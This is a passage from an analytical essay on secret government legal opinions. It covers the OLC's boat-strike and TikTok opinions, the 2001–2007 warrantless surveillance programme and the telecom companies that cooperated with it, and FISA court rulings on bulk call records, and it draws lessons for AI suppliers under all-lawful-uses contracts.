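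The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Constitutional Rights requested the memo under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for it in December 2025. Their suit concerns only whether the public may read it, so Engelmayer has not had to decide whether the strikes are legal. The government relied mainly on an exemption for documents that a legal privilege would protect in ordinary litigation. It claimed three privileges:

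- The deliberative process privilege covers advice that officials receive before they make a decision, so that they can discuss it frankly.
- The attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice.
- The presidential communications privilege covers confidential communications that the president or close advisers seek or receive while the president is making a decision.

The working-law doctrine defeats the first two. An agency may keep advice private while it is still deciding, but once it applies the advice as its own rule, the public is entitled to know that rule. Engelmayer, quoting an appeals court, said an agency may not keep a "body of secret law" that it applies.

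For years the government had persuaded courts that OLC opinions fall outside this doctrine. In a brief quoted in emptywheel's *DOJ Confirms One or More Agencies Acted* (2016), it argued that the OLC cannot set another agency's policy, so an agency that acts consistently with OLC advice has not turned the advice into law. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington accepted similar reasoning and let the government withhold an OLC opinion on the FBI's access to telephone records. The Justice Department (2026) made the argument again in the boat-strike case, describing the memo as nonbinding advice that helped the president decide.

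Engelmayer disagreed on the evidence. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had testified on 30 April 2026 that commanders were rigorously following the opinion. The Justice Department (2026) replied that the plaintiffs had misread his testimony. In his decision of 30 September, quoted in the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026), Engelmayer found that the Defense Department had treated the opinion "as its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes". Because of that finding, neither the deliberative process privilege nor the attorney-client privilege protected the opinion.

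The government's position in court is hard to reconcile with its practice elsewhere. The OLC decides whether attacking a boat would be legal, though not whether to attack it, and agencies treat its answer as binding. An all-lawful-uses clause depends on the same answer, so "advice" that settles which uses are lawful has much the same effect on the supplier as a rule.

Engelmayer still did not order the memo's release, because the working-law finding does not remove the presidential communications privilege. That privilege protects whole documents, including final ones, and the White House had asked for this memo while the president was deciding whether to attack. But the privilege can lapse if officials share the document beyond the president's close advisers for a purpose other than helping the president decide. The government had argued at a June hearing that the privilege holds even for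 binding agency law, and even after wide distribution to officials with no part in the decision, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo*.

Engelmayer ordered the government to give him, for his private review, a sworn list of everyone with access to the memo, including their names and titles and the dates and purposes of their access. The Pentagon's general counsel had said only that the readers were senior officials, military leaders and their lawyers, all with security clearances and a need to know. On 8 October the government asked Engelmayer to withdraw the order, arguing that circulation within the executive branch could never waive the privilege and that naming the readers to a judge would violate the separation of powers. On 27 October he refused, calling both arguments "baseless". He pointed out that if the memo's circulation was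 as limited as it claimed, the list would give the government an easy way to win.

The government filed a second declaration from Watzel and a further brief on 10 November. Colin Kalmbacher (2026), in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*, reported on 21 November that the ACLU was urging Engelmayer to reject the government's arguments for secrecy. At that point he had not ruled on release. The government could still win on the remaining privilege, and the military would then keep following a rule that the public cannot read. The test for that privilege also rewards secrecy within the government, because an opinion is easier to withhold if fewer of the people carrying it out have seen it.

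### The TikTok opinion

The TikTok opinion involved a far less serious question, and the OLC published its reasoning. In December 2022 Congress banned from federal government devices "the social networking service TikTok" and any successor "developed or provided by ByteDance Limited or an entity owned by ByteDance Limited". A separate 2024 law banned TikTok nationwide unless ByteDance, the Chinese company that created the app, gave up control of it. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly American owners took over the US app, leaving ByteDance with a stake of 19.9%, but Congress did not change the 2022 statute.

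The White House asked whether officials could now use TikTok on their work phones. In *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (16 July 2026), T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that they could. He read the words "the social networking service TikTok" as covering only a version that ByteDance or a company it owned had developed or provided. He found that the joint venture, not ByteDance, was now providing the app and retraining its recommendation algorithm. The answer therefore depended on whether ByteDance "owned" the joint venture, which Gaiser interpreted to mean holding a controlling stake.

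Gaiser gave three reasons. First, in ordinary speech, people call Mark Zuckerberg the owner of Meta because he controls it, but they don't call someone with a few shares the owner. Second, the 2024 law treats a foreign stake of less than 20% as too small to count as control. Third, Congress wanted to keep government data away from China, and a minority shareholder without control could not easily obtain that data. Gaiser relied largely on a letter from the joint venture's own lawyer for the facts about control and data security.

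Gaiser also answered the objection that Congress may have wanted stricter rules for government phones, since the 2022 statute, unlike the 2024 law, has no exception for a sale. He conceded that a comparison of the two laws "could point in either direction", but thought that the ordinary meaning of ownership and the purpose of both laws favoured his view. The 2024 law covers apps that ByteDance has "owned or controlled", and he did not address the difficulty that "or controlled" adds nothing if ownership already means control.

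Mike Masnick, writing for the technology blog Techdirt, argued that Congress could have written "controlled" in the 2022 law if it had meant that. He also noted that users had kept the same app, which makes it odd to say that a law banning TikTok by name no longer covers it. A court could easily have rejected Gaiser's reading, though it is not absurd. The question may never reach a court, because someone who objects to TikTok on a federal employee's phone would struggle to show the personal injury needed to sue.

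The opinion is a public example of case A, the reinterpretation of an unchanged statute. The new meaning took effect well before the public saw any reasoning for it. In February, the OLC had told the White House that the ban would not apply if the security risks were gone. On 10 March, it said the joint venture's letter showed that they were. The White House then told staff they could download the app, subject to their agencies' rules. The budget office's 2023 guidance against TikTok stayed in force until 10 August, when the office's director, Russell Vought (2026), cancelled it in *Rescission of M-23-13*, "pursuant to" the OLC opinion.

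### Whether the office can refuse its own client

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, argued in *The Decline and Fall of the American Republic* (2010) that the OLC is badly designed for its work. It writes opinions that read like a court's, but a political appointee leads it, its client is the president who appointed them, and it hears no opposing side. Ackerman proposed replacing it in this role with an executive-branch tribunal of nine judges serving staggered twelve-year terms. His main evidence was the Bush administration's legal advice on torture, which he attributed to this structure and not only to a few bad lawyers.

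Later events give Ackerman's argument some support. The Washington Post report found that courts had struck down some Trump administration actions that the OLC had approved. The office also rules on the executive branch's own secrecy. It concluded that executive privilege may cover the president's communications with private advisers, in an opinion analysed in *What OLC's Latest Opinion Means for Congressional Oversight of the Private Sector* (Wright and Ganapathy, 2026). Hopes of promotion may also affect the advice. Bybee became a federal appeals judge in 2003, while his memo was still secret, and Gaiser was up for a judgeship in November 2026. *On the Gaiser Nomination* (Eugene Fidell and Lepper, 2026) opposed his appointment because of his legal advice on the Iran war and the boat strikes. This doesn't prove that either man shaped his advice to win promotion, but the prospect of promotion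 is the sort of incentive that worried Ackerman.

Trevor Morrison, a law professor who had worked in the OLC and Obama's White House, replied in a 2011 review that Ackerman had drawn too much from a few notorious memos. In an earlier study of the office's published opinions, Morrison had found that it usually followed its own precedents and seldom overruled them. A lawyer who has to explain away an earlier opinion has less room to please the current president. Morrison also thought that the office's reputation for independence was valuable to presidents, since its approval would reassure nobody if it approved everything. His study is limited because it covered published opinions, and the worst of the Bush-era advice was secret when the office gave it.

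Goldsmith offers his own experience as evidence that professional norms can hold under pressure. He withdrew an interrogation memo issued under a president from his own party, and in 2004 he refused to approve part of the administration's warrantless surveillance. These episodes show that the office can correct itself, but the correction on interrogation required a new head of the office and came only after a leak.

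The office has also refused presidents in public. In 1988 it rejected the theory that the Constitution already gave President Reagan a line-item veto, the power to strike single items from a spending bill. In 2014 it told the Obama administration that it could not offer protection from deportation to the parents of people brought to the country illegally as children, though it approved a similar plan for parents of citizens and permanent residents. The office approved the January 2026 operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Just Security found that its lawyers repeatedly conceded in their memo how little factual support they had received for the administration's claims.

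A president can also go ahead after the OLC refuses to approve an action. In 2011 the OLC's acting head, Caroline Krass, thought the bombing of Libya counted as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, so that Obama would have to end it or get approval from Congress. Obama instead accepted the opposing view of his White House counsel and the State Department's legal adviser, and the bombing continued. The public learned of the OLC's refusal from a newspaper report.

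Nobody outside the government can say how often the office refuses. According to Watzel, it publishes opinions at its own discretion after consulting the agency that asked, and an agency that has dropped an illegal plan has little reason to want the plan made public. Suppose the office gave 100 opinions in a year, 30 of them refusals, and published 20 approvals and 2 refusals. The published opinions would suggest a refusal rate of 9% instead of 30%. They could also overstate the rate if the office liked to publish refusals that made it look independent.

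Even the true rate of refusals would be hard to interpret, because an agency that expects a refusal may not ask, or may change its plan after a phone call and then receive written approval for the revised version. Watzel argues that forced disclosure would make this worse, because officials would seek less detailed oral advice or none at all. That is plausible, but the advice on the boat strikes began in a meeting even though the office expected to keep it confidential. The OLC Reporting Act, a 2008 bill that Yin wanted Congress to pass, would have required the attorney general to tell Congress about certain opinions that freed the executive branch from a statute. It would have exposed some secret permissions, but not the refusals that the office's defenders would need to count.

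## Warrantless surveillance from 2001 to 2007 and the companies that took part

In November 2001 the OLC secretly approved a surveillance programme that a federal statute appeared to forbid, and in March 2004 it refused to approve part of it. American telephone and internet companies supplied much of the data throughout, because the government had assured them in writing that the programme was lawful. These companies are the closest precedent for an AI company that signs an all-lawful-uses clause, since they also relied on the government's account of legal advice they could not read.

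Congress passed FISA in 1978, after investigations showed that presidents of both parties had wiretapped Americans without warrants. FISA generally requires the government to get an order from the FISA court before it conducts electronic surveillance inside the country for intelligence purposes. Congress made FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of conducting such surveillance, and made it a crime for an official to conduct it "except as authorized by statute". After Congress declares war, the president may order surveillance without a court order for 15 days, which the drafters thought would give Congress time to amend the law.

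The Justice Department applied these rules strictly before 2001. In 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, proposed tracing chains of calls through American telephone numbers while hiding those numbers from its analysts. According to a leaked draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), department lawyers replied that this was electronic surveillance under FISA and not permitted.

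### The October 2001 authorisation

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, what more he could do. Hayden said he could do nothing more under existing law, then described what he could do with more authority. Congress might have granted that authority, since the House intelligence committee was already asking for help with a bill to amend FISA. The NSA's general counsel wrote to the White House about amending FISA on 20 September, but the agency's inspector general found no record of a reply.

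President Bush instead signed a secret authorisation on 4 October 2001. David Addington, the vice president's counsel, had drafted it without help from the NSA's lawyers or the Justice Department, according to a classified report by the inspectors general of five agencies (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009). The government released a redacted version of the report in 2015 after The New York Times sued for it. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the authorisation's "form and legality" on the day he first learned of the programme, which the NSA code-named Stellar Wind.

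The NSA could collect four types of data:

- the content of telephone calls
- the content of emails and other internet communications
- telephone metadata, such as the numbers, time and duration of a call
- internet metadata, such as the addresses on an email

To intercept the content of a communication, the NSA needed probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or involved in international terrorism, but its own staff, rather than a judge, decided whether that standard was met. The agency also collected metadata in bulk and searched it for the contacts of suspect numbers and addresses, and typically for the contacts of those contacts. In 2006 it estimated that its analysts would see about one in every four million of the telephone records it held.

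The first authorisation allowed the NSA to intercept calls with both ends inside the United States. Hayden said he hadn't noticed this until Addington pointed it out, and that he told Addington the agency would not intercept such calls. Hayden's own policy kept the NSA from intercepting Americans' domestic calls until the White House narrowed the text in November.

Bush had signed 43 authorisations by December 2006, each lasting between 30 and 60 days. Before each renewal, intelligence officials wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, and the OLC used it to judge whether warrantless searches were still reasonable. Some of the officials called these assessments the "scary memos". In the early years the CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph recommending the surveillance, and recalled that the White House had supplied the wording. If CIA lawyers found a draft unpersuasive,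 they asked the analysts for more threat information. The procedure was designed to produce a renewal, although the inspectors general found that intelligence readily supported the later assessments.

### Yoo's argument from presidential power

John Yoo, who later wrote most of the interrogation memo, produced the first OLC opinion on the programme four weeks after it began. Yoo (2001), in *Constitutionality of Expanded Electronic Surveillance Techniques Against Terrorists*, conceded a good deal. He did not believe that the programme's procedures could satisfy FISA, and he thought the FISA court was unlikely to approve surveillance of entire communications networks. He nevertheless concluded that the programme was legal, in five steps:

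1. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, which includes a power to search without warrants to protect the country from foreign attack.
2. Congress cannot take away a power that the Constitution gives the president, so FISA would be unconstitutional if it prohibited these searches.
3. Courts avoid reading a statute in a way that raises such a conflict unless Congress has clearly demanded it, and Congress had not done so in FISA.
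4. FISA is therefore only a "safe harbor". Surveillance under a FISA order is presumptively reasonable, but the president can also proceed without one.
5. The remaining test is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits only unreasonable searches, and preventing another attack outweighed the loss of privacy.

Yoo thus turned a law that required a court order into one that merely offered the president the option of getting one.

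He needed even less argument to set aside Executive Order 12333, which also restricts surveillance of Americans. He wrote that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it, and need not tell the public. This is hard to dispute as a matter of presidential power, since the president alone makes these orders. But it means that an AI company reading the published order cannot know whether the president has secretly waived part of it.

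The third step is the weakest. Congress had called FISA the exclusive means and backed it with criminal penalties, and it is hard to see what clearer statement it could have made. Yoo also left out the 15-day rule for declared wars, which shows that Congress had considered wartime and decided how long a president could act alone. As in the interrogation memo, he did not discuss *Youngstown*. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president's power is at its lowest when he defies the will of Congress, and lawyers usually treat Jackson's opinion as the leading analysis.

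Yoo had some support in the case law. Several appeals courts had upheld warrantless searches for foreign intelligence, and in November 2002 the court that hears FISA appeals said it took this presidential power for granted and that FISA could not encroach on it. But the earlier cases concerned surveillance from before FISA, when no statute restricted it, and the 2002 remark was not necessary to the decision.

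The Office of Legal Counsel eventually disowned the claim about Congress. In its *Status of Certain OLC Opinions* (2009), Bradbury listed propositions the office no longer accepted. Yoo had repeated in a 2002 memo his view that FISA contains no clear restriction on the president, and Bradbury wrote that this view was "not supported by convincing reasoning".

Very few people could have told Yoo any of this in 2001, because he was the only OLC lawyer the White House allowed to know about the programme until he left in May 2003. Bybee, his superior, was never told. Yoo noted that his memo had skipped the office's usual review. Yoo (2002) defended warrantless surveillance in a letter to the FISA court's incoming presiding judge, who could read it at the White House but not keep it. She did not rule on the programme, because nobody had brought a case about it to her.

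The NSA ran the programme but was not allowed to see the opinion. When its general counsel asked for it, Addington refused but read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone. In December 2003 Addington also turned down the NSA's inspector general, who found it "strange" that the agency had to run a legally doubtful programme without knowing the theory behind it. The NSA's lawyers said they had concluded independently that the programme was legal, but they did not formally write down their reasons. The government first released the opinion to the public in March 2011, so heavily redacted that only "snippets" were visible, according to emptywheel's *Newly Released OLC Opinion Reveals How Yoo Relied on Eliminating Fourth Amendment* (2011). A much fuller text followed in 2018.

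### The March 2004 confrontation

Patrick Philbin took over Yoo's role in 2003 and told Ashcroft that August that the legal analysis had problems, though he thought its conclusions were probably right. Goldsmith became head of the OLC in October. Both men advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the programme while they worked on a better analysis, and he did so through January 2004. Under the good-faith reading of "lawful", the programme would have remained lawful throughout those months, even though Ashcroft's advisers had told him that its written justification was unsound.

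By early March, Goldsmith and Philbin had found that Yoo's memos did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was collecting. They could defend three of the four types of collection but not the bulk collection of internet metadata, which they thought FISA and the criminal wiretap law prohibited. The NSA's lawyers had avoided the problem by using an unusual definition of "acquire," under which the agency acquired a communication only when someone selected it for analysis, not when the agency copied the data.

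The authorisation was due to expire on 11 March. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009) describes the week before in detail. On 4 March Ashcroft went into hospital with pancreatitis, leaving his deputy, James Comey, in charge. On 9 March Vice President Cheney warned Comey that refusing to approve the renewal would put "thousands" of lives at risk, but Comey still refused.

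The next evening Bush sent his counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and his chief of staff, Andrew Card, to Ashcroft's bedside in intensive care. Gonzales brought the new authorisation. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin reached the room first. According to Comey, Ashcroft set out his legal objections and then said they did not matter, because Comey was now the attorney general. Gonzales and Card left after about five minutes.

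Bush signed the authorisation the following morning, and Gonzales certified it in the attorney general's place. In the new text, Bush asserted that his power as commander in chief overrode any contrary law, including FISA. Gonzales told Goldsmith that the president had now interpreted the law and that the Justice Department should not contradict him.

Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, drafted resignation letters. Yet Goldsmith advised Comey on 12 March that the president's determination bound the entire executive branch, and Comey did not order the FBI to stop cooperating. Mueller, however, told Bush that day that he had an independent obligation to make sure the FBI acted legally, and that a presidential order could not satisfy it.

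Comey repeated his advice in writing on 16 March, and Gonzales replied that the president had already settled the question for the executive branch. Bush changed course the next day. The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk on 26 March and blocked access to the metadata it already had. It kept collecting the other three types of data, and resumed bulk collection of internet metadata in July under an order from the FISA court.

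Bush heard the Justice Department's objection and signed the authorisation anyway. He later changed the programme, apparently because he risked losing the FBI director and much of the department's leadership. The White House's reluctant decision to tell Philbin, Goldsmith and Comey about the programme also contributed to the change. The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" that the government had relied on a single lawyer for the first two years.

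### Goldsmith's replacement memo

Goldsmith's 108-page *Review of the Legality of the STELLAR WIND Program* (2004), dated 6 May, gave the programme a new legal basis. A week after the September 2001 attacks, Congress had passed a resolution authorising the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. Armies have long intercepted their enemies' messages, so Goldsmith read the resolution as permission to intercept al-Qaeda's. FISA forbids surveillance except where a statute authorises it, and he considered the resolution such a statute. If the resolution was ambiguous, he thought it should be read to avoid a conflict with the president's constitutional powers.

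Goldsmith's main argument was more modest than Yoo's because it relied on Congress's consent and covered only al-Qaeda and its affiliates, whereas Yoo's theory had no obvious limit. But the resolution does not mention surveillance, and if a formal declaration of war suspends FISA's court requirement for only 15 days, it would be odd for a vaguer measure to suspend it for years. Congress would also have had little reason to amend FISA in October 2001 if it had just exempted the main targets.

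Later Supreme Court rulings help both sides. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), a plurality held that the same resolution authorised the military to detain an American captured in Afghanistan, despite a statute against detaining citizens without an act of Congress. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court held that the resolution did not expand the president's power to set up military commissions. A judge in Detroit ruled the interceptions illegal in August 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case the next year because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had intercepted their communications. No appeals court decided whether the resolution authorised the surveillance, so the court reading of "lawful" gives no final answer on Stellar Wind.

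### What the companies were told

The NSA needed the companies because they owned the cables and switches. Three of them, labelled A, B and C in the draft NSA report, carried about 81% of calls into and out of the United States. Agency staff approached all three in the week of 8 October 2001 and told them that taking part was voluntary. Each agreed, and they began supplying data once they knew that formal letters were on the way.

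The NSA sent companies 147 such letters between October 2001 and December 2006. In the first, Hayden wrote that the president had authorised the request under Article II of the Constitution, with the attorney general's legal concurrence. Later letters added that the attorney general had reviewed the assistance and found it a lawful exercise of the president's powers as commander in chief. The letters did not include the legal analysis behind these conclusions.

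Gonzales later told the inspectors general that no law required the attorney general to certify the programme. The attorney general was asked to do so partly because the cooperating companies needed to know he had approved it. The letters of 12 March 2004 instead named the president's counsel as the official who had approved the programme, which was a clue to the crisis in Washington. The NSA Office of the Inspector General recorded no company objections to the change.

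Under the federal wiretap statute, a company that assists with surveillance is protected from lawsuits if it has a court order, or a written certification from the attorney general that no warrant is required and that "all statutory requirements have been met". Hayden's letters were neither. In June 2003 Company C pressed for more than Hayden's letters and received one from Ashcroft, but he too relied on Article II. The attorney general first used the statutory wording on 24 January 2006, five weeks after The New York Times had revealed the programme, and applied it to past assistance as well.

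The draft report describes how seven companies responded:

| Company | What the NSA wanted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A | Content and metadata | Agreed in October 2001 |
| B | Content and metadata | Agreed in October 2001 |
| C | Content and metadata | Agreed in October 2001, then asked for the attorney general's written opinion in 2003 |
| D | Support from an internet provider | Supplied a limited amount of email content for several months in 2003 |
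| E | Call records, for security at the 2002 Winter Olympics | The chief executive agreed, but the general counsel later decided against it |
| F | Email content | Asked for the attorney general to certify legality, and did not take part because of liability concerns |
| G | Support for the programme | The general counsel wanted an outside lawyer's opinion, and the NSA dropped the request |

Company G's lawyer wanted outside advice, as any cautious lawyer would, and the NSA decided that the company's data was not worth letting another person into the secret. An AI company that wants outside advice on a classified use could easily get the same response.

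### Qwest's reported refusal

The best-known refusal came from Qwest, a Denver telephone company. USA Today reported in May 2006 that Qwest had declined to give the NSA its customers' call records because the agency had no warrant. According to the newspaper, Qwest suggested that the agency go to the FISA court or get a letter from the attorney general's office, but the agency would do neither. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive until June 2002, confirmed that Nacchio had refused after learning that the government had no legal order and did not intend to seek one.

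Nacchio later claimed that the NSA had punished Qwest by denying it classified contracts, and that the agency's requests had begun in February 2001, months before the attacks. He made these claims while defending himself against insider trading charges, and a jury convicted him in 2007. No court established that his claims were true. There is stronger evidence that Qwest refused the NSA's requests than that the NSA retaliated. The draft does not name Company E. Qwest was the main local telephone company in Salt Lake City, where the Olympics took place, which might suggest that it was Company E, but the draft says that Company E's chief executive agreed to help.

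After the programme became public, one of the participating companies told the NSA that it would rather have a court order compelling it to provide telephone metadata, although the OLC had found the existing arrangement legally supportable. That request led the government to move the collection to the FISA court in May 2006. The company had this leverage throughout, but used it only once its customers knew enough to sue.

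### The AT&T suits and the 2008 immunity

On 31 January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of the company's customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*. The group's main evidence came from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, who described equipment in San Francisco that copied internet traffic into a secret room. The government asked the judge, Vaughn Walker, to dismiss the case to protect state secrets. He refused in July 2006. He also rejected AT&T's claim to immunity, reasoning that no reasonable company could have thought the alleged mass interception of domestic communications was legal.

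Dozens of similar suits followed. FISA sets minimum damages of $1,000 for each person whose communications the defendant unlawfully intercepted, so a class of 10 million customers could have claimed $10 billion.

Congress ended the suits with the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on 10 July 2008. Section 802 of the amended FISA required a judge to dismiss a suit over a company's help with the 2001–2007 programme if the attorney general certified that two conditions were met and substantial evidence supported the certification. The programme had to have been designed to detect or prevent terrorist attacks. The company also had to have received a written request from the attorney general, the head of an intelligence agency or one of their deputies, indicating that the president had authorised the activity and that it was "determined to be lawful". Suits against companies that had not helped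 also qualified for dismissal. The judge could examine the evidence in secret and could not reveal which ground applied.

These conditions closely match the letters the companies already had. An agency head's signature was enough, so Hayden's letters qualified. Congress did not specify who had to determine that the activity was lawful, so the letters from March 2004, when the Justice Department had refused to approve the programme, also qualified. The judge did not have to ask whether the determination was correct, or even whether the company had reasonably believed it.

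Walker dismissed the cases in June 2009, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in December 2011, in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*. The plaintiffs argued that Congress had given the attorney general too much power by letting him choose which suits to end. Judge Margaret McKeown answered that Congress had given him enough guidance for that choice and that courts still reviewed the evidence. She added that customers could still sue the government. The court revived one such suit, *Jewel v. NSA*, the same day, but the suit failed a decade later because the plaintiffs lacked enough evidence that the NSA had collected their communications.

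In October 2007, the Senate intelligence committee had argued for immunity on the grounds that the companies had acted in good faith, in an emergency, on assurances from the highest levels of government, and that the government would need such help again. The companies could not defend themselves properly, because the government's claim of state secrecy prevented them from showing a court their letters. The NSA's own lawyers, including its general counsel, were not allowed to read Yoo's memo. This strengthens the case for immunity, because a telephone company could hardly have been expected to find the memo's flaws.

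But the companies could see without reading the opinion that required paperwork was missing. FISA and the wiretap statute were public, and under both a company needed a court order or a specific form of certification. Qwest reportedly noticed that it had neither, and Company F asked for the attorney general's assurance before it would help. The argument that a supplier cannot judge classified law is therefore weaker here than it would be on a close legal question.

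The 2008 settlement rewarded companies that had accepted a written assurance without testing it. They kept their relationships with the NSA and ultimately paid no damages, while a company that had insisted on a court order gained nothing from its caution. The government also learned that an assurance could secure a supplier's help even if the legal reasoning behind it was unsound.

Congress tried to prevent a repeat. The immunity covers only assistance with activities authorised up to 17 January 2007. In the same act, Congress restated that FISA was exclusive and provided that only an express statutory authorisation could create a further exception, which would defeat Goldsmith's argument from the 2001 resolution. It also required any future certification to a company that relies on statutory authority to identify the specific provision, which the company can look up, unlike a secret OLC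 opinion.

An AI supplier would have less information than the telephone companies had. They received a new letter at each renewal and knew what data they were handing over, whereas an all-lawful-uses clause gives permission once, in advance, for uses the supplier may never hear about. The supplier probably also faces less risk of being sued, because it provides a tool for analysing data the government already holds, not its own customers' calls. It would therefore have less of the fear of liability that led some companies to refuse the NSA.

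## Secret court rulings and the bulk collection of telephone records

On 24 May 2006 Judge Malcolm Howard of the FISA court ordered the telephone companies to give the NSA, every day, records of all their customers' calls, including local ones. One of the companies had asked for such an order. The NSA had been collecting these records since 2001 on the president's authority alone, and now a judge had approved it. But Howard had heard only from the government, and the public could not read his order or find out how a statute about "relevant" records had come to cover almost everyone's calls.

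### How the FISA court works

The Chief Justice chooses the court's 11 judges from sitting federal trial judges, without a vote in Congress. They serve for up to seven years, mostly hearing ordinary cases in their home districts and taking turns on FISA work in Washington. A long-serving Chief Justice therefore eventually chooses the whole court. By mid-2013 John Roberts had chosen all 11, ten of whom had first become judges under Republican presidents.

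To wiretap a suspect under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The judge reviews the application *ex parte*, hearing only the government's side, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. Judges also issue ordinary search warrants this way, because a suspect who knew about the application could destroy the evidence. But in a criminal case, the defendant's lawyer can usually read the warrant application later and challenge it. Most FISA targets never learn of the surveillance, and the few whom the government prosecutes almost never see the application.

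A one-sided hearing is a poor way to decide what a statute means, though it is a reasonable way to decide whether to tap one suspect's phone. The meaning of a statute affects people who aren't suspects, and nobody at the hearing argues for them.

The executive branch controls the secrecy of the rulings, so when a judge proposes publishing an opinion, intelligence officials first decide what to black out. If the court refuses an application, the government can appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, whose three judges the Chief Justice also chooses, and then to the Supreme Court. A company that receives an order can also challenge it. Yahoo did so in 2007 and lost in both FISA courts. Customers can't appeal because they don't know about the order, so if the company complies without challenging it, no higher court examines the government's reading of the law.

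The court refused only 11 of roughly 34,000 surveillance applications between 1979 and 2012, and critics often call it a rubber stamp for that reason. The 11 refusals don't include applications that the government changed or withdrew after the court's staff objected. The presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that about 24% of the applications in one three-month period of 2013 had changed substantially. Both figures mostly concern individual targets, so they are weak evidence of how well the court interprets statutes.

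### How every call became "relevant"

Section 215 of the Patriot Act (2001) let the FBI ask the FISA court for an order to produce "any tangible things", such as business records. In March 2006 Congress tightened the section by requiring the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the things it wanted were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Two months later the government persuaded Malcolm Howard, a FISA court judge, that this wording covered telephone companies' entire calling records.

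The government never claimed that most of the calls had anything to do with terrorism. The Justice Department set out its argument publicly in a white paper in August 2013, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. In lawsuits and grand jury inquiries, "relevant" material includes anything that could reasonably lead to evidence, as well as the evidence itself.
2. Courts sometimes let investigators take a large body of records, most of them useless, when they can't pick out the useful ones beforehand.
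3. Some of the country's calls involve terrorists, but the NSA can find them only by searching a complete set that goes back several years.
4. The whole set is therefore relevant, even though almost none of the records in it would be relevant alone.

The first two steps have respectable support in case law. The jump to the fourth step is the problem, because the same reasoning would cover bank transfers, medical files or any other records that might include a terrorist's. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog within the executive branch, later pointed out that on this reasoning everything becomes relevant once the government can search everything effectively. This is uncomfortable for a company that sells AI models, because a better search tool would then give the government a legal right to more data.

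The government's answer was that the FISA court limited what the NSA did with the records afterwards. An analyst could search them only by starting from a "seed", a telephone number that the NSA reasonably suspected of a link to particular terrorist groups. The NSA also had to delete records after five years. But the analyst could follow the calls outwards from the seed for three steps, or "hops". The Board illustrated this by assuming that each number had 75 contacts that had not already appeared in the search:

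| Hop | Calculation | New numbers reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 75 × 75 | 5,625 |
| 3 | 75 × 75 × 75 | 421,875 |

One search would therefore reach about 427,000 numbers. The NSA used around 300 seeds in 2012, and if their contacts never overlapped, 300 searches would reach about 128 million numbers. The real total was certainly lower, because friends have contacts in common, as do suspects. Still, the suspicion requirement did little to protect everyone else, because the NSA needed grounds to suspect only the seed. President Obama cut the limit to two hops in January 2014, which reduces the total in this example to 5,700 numbers per search.

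The orders covered more than the NSA collected, and the legal theory behind them extended to all Americans' call records. Officials told reporters in February 2014 that the NSA was by then receiving less than 30% of those records because it had not kept up with the shift to mobile phones. This limit was technical, and the NSA was trying to overcome it.

### The first explanation and the first open ruling

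Government lawyers went back to the FISA court for renewed approval roughly every 90 days. By July 2013, 14 judges had approved the collection 34 times, but none had written a full explanation of why the statute allowed it. Howard's 2006 order on telephone records contained almost no legal reasoning. The court had accepted a similar argument in a long opinion on internet metadata in July 2004, but that opinion relied on a different part of FISA.

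In June 2013 The Guardian published one of the orders, addressed to a Verizon subsidiary, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it. Judge Claire Eagan then wrote the court's first full justification of the telephone programme, dated 29 August. She agreed with the government that the records were relevant. She also reasoned that Congress had accepted the interpretation by renewing Section 215 in 2011, after the government offered members a classified description of the programme. She noted that no company had ever challenged an order.

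The Board came to the opposite conclusion in January 2014, by three votes to two. The majority found that the records had no connection to any particular FBI investigation when the NSA collected them, and that "relevant" could not cover all of them. Apart from the meaning of "relevant", the majority objected that the statute let the FBI obtain records, but the companies were sending them to the NSA. It also found nothing in the statute that allowed a court to make companies hand over new records each day as they created them. The two dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the government's reading was reasonable and gave weight to the many judges who had approved it.

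The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab, but the Board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. A similar review would be hard to get today. The Board's future was uncertain in June 2026 while courts considered the Trump administration's dismissal of its Democratic members, according to Reason's *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (2026).

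The ACLU was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary named in the leaked order, so it could show that the NSA had collected its records, which earlier plaintiffs could not do. The ACLU sued within a week of the leak. A trial judge upheld the programme, but on 7 May 2015 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in New York, ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 had never authorised it.

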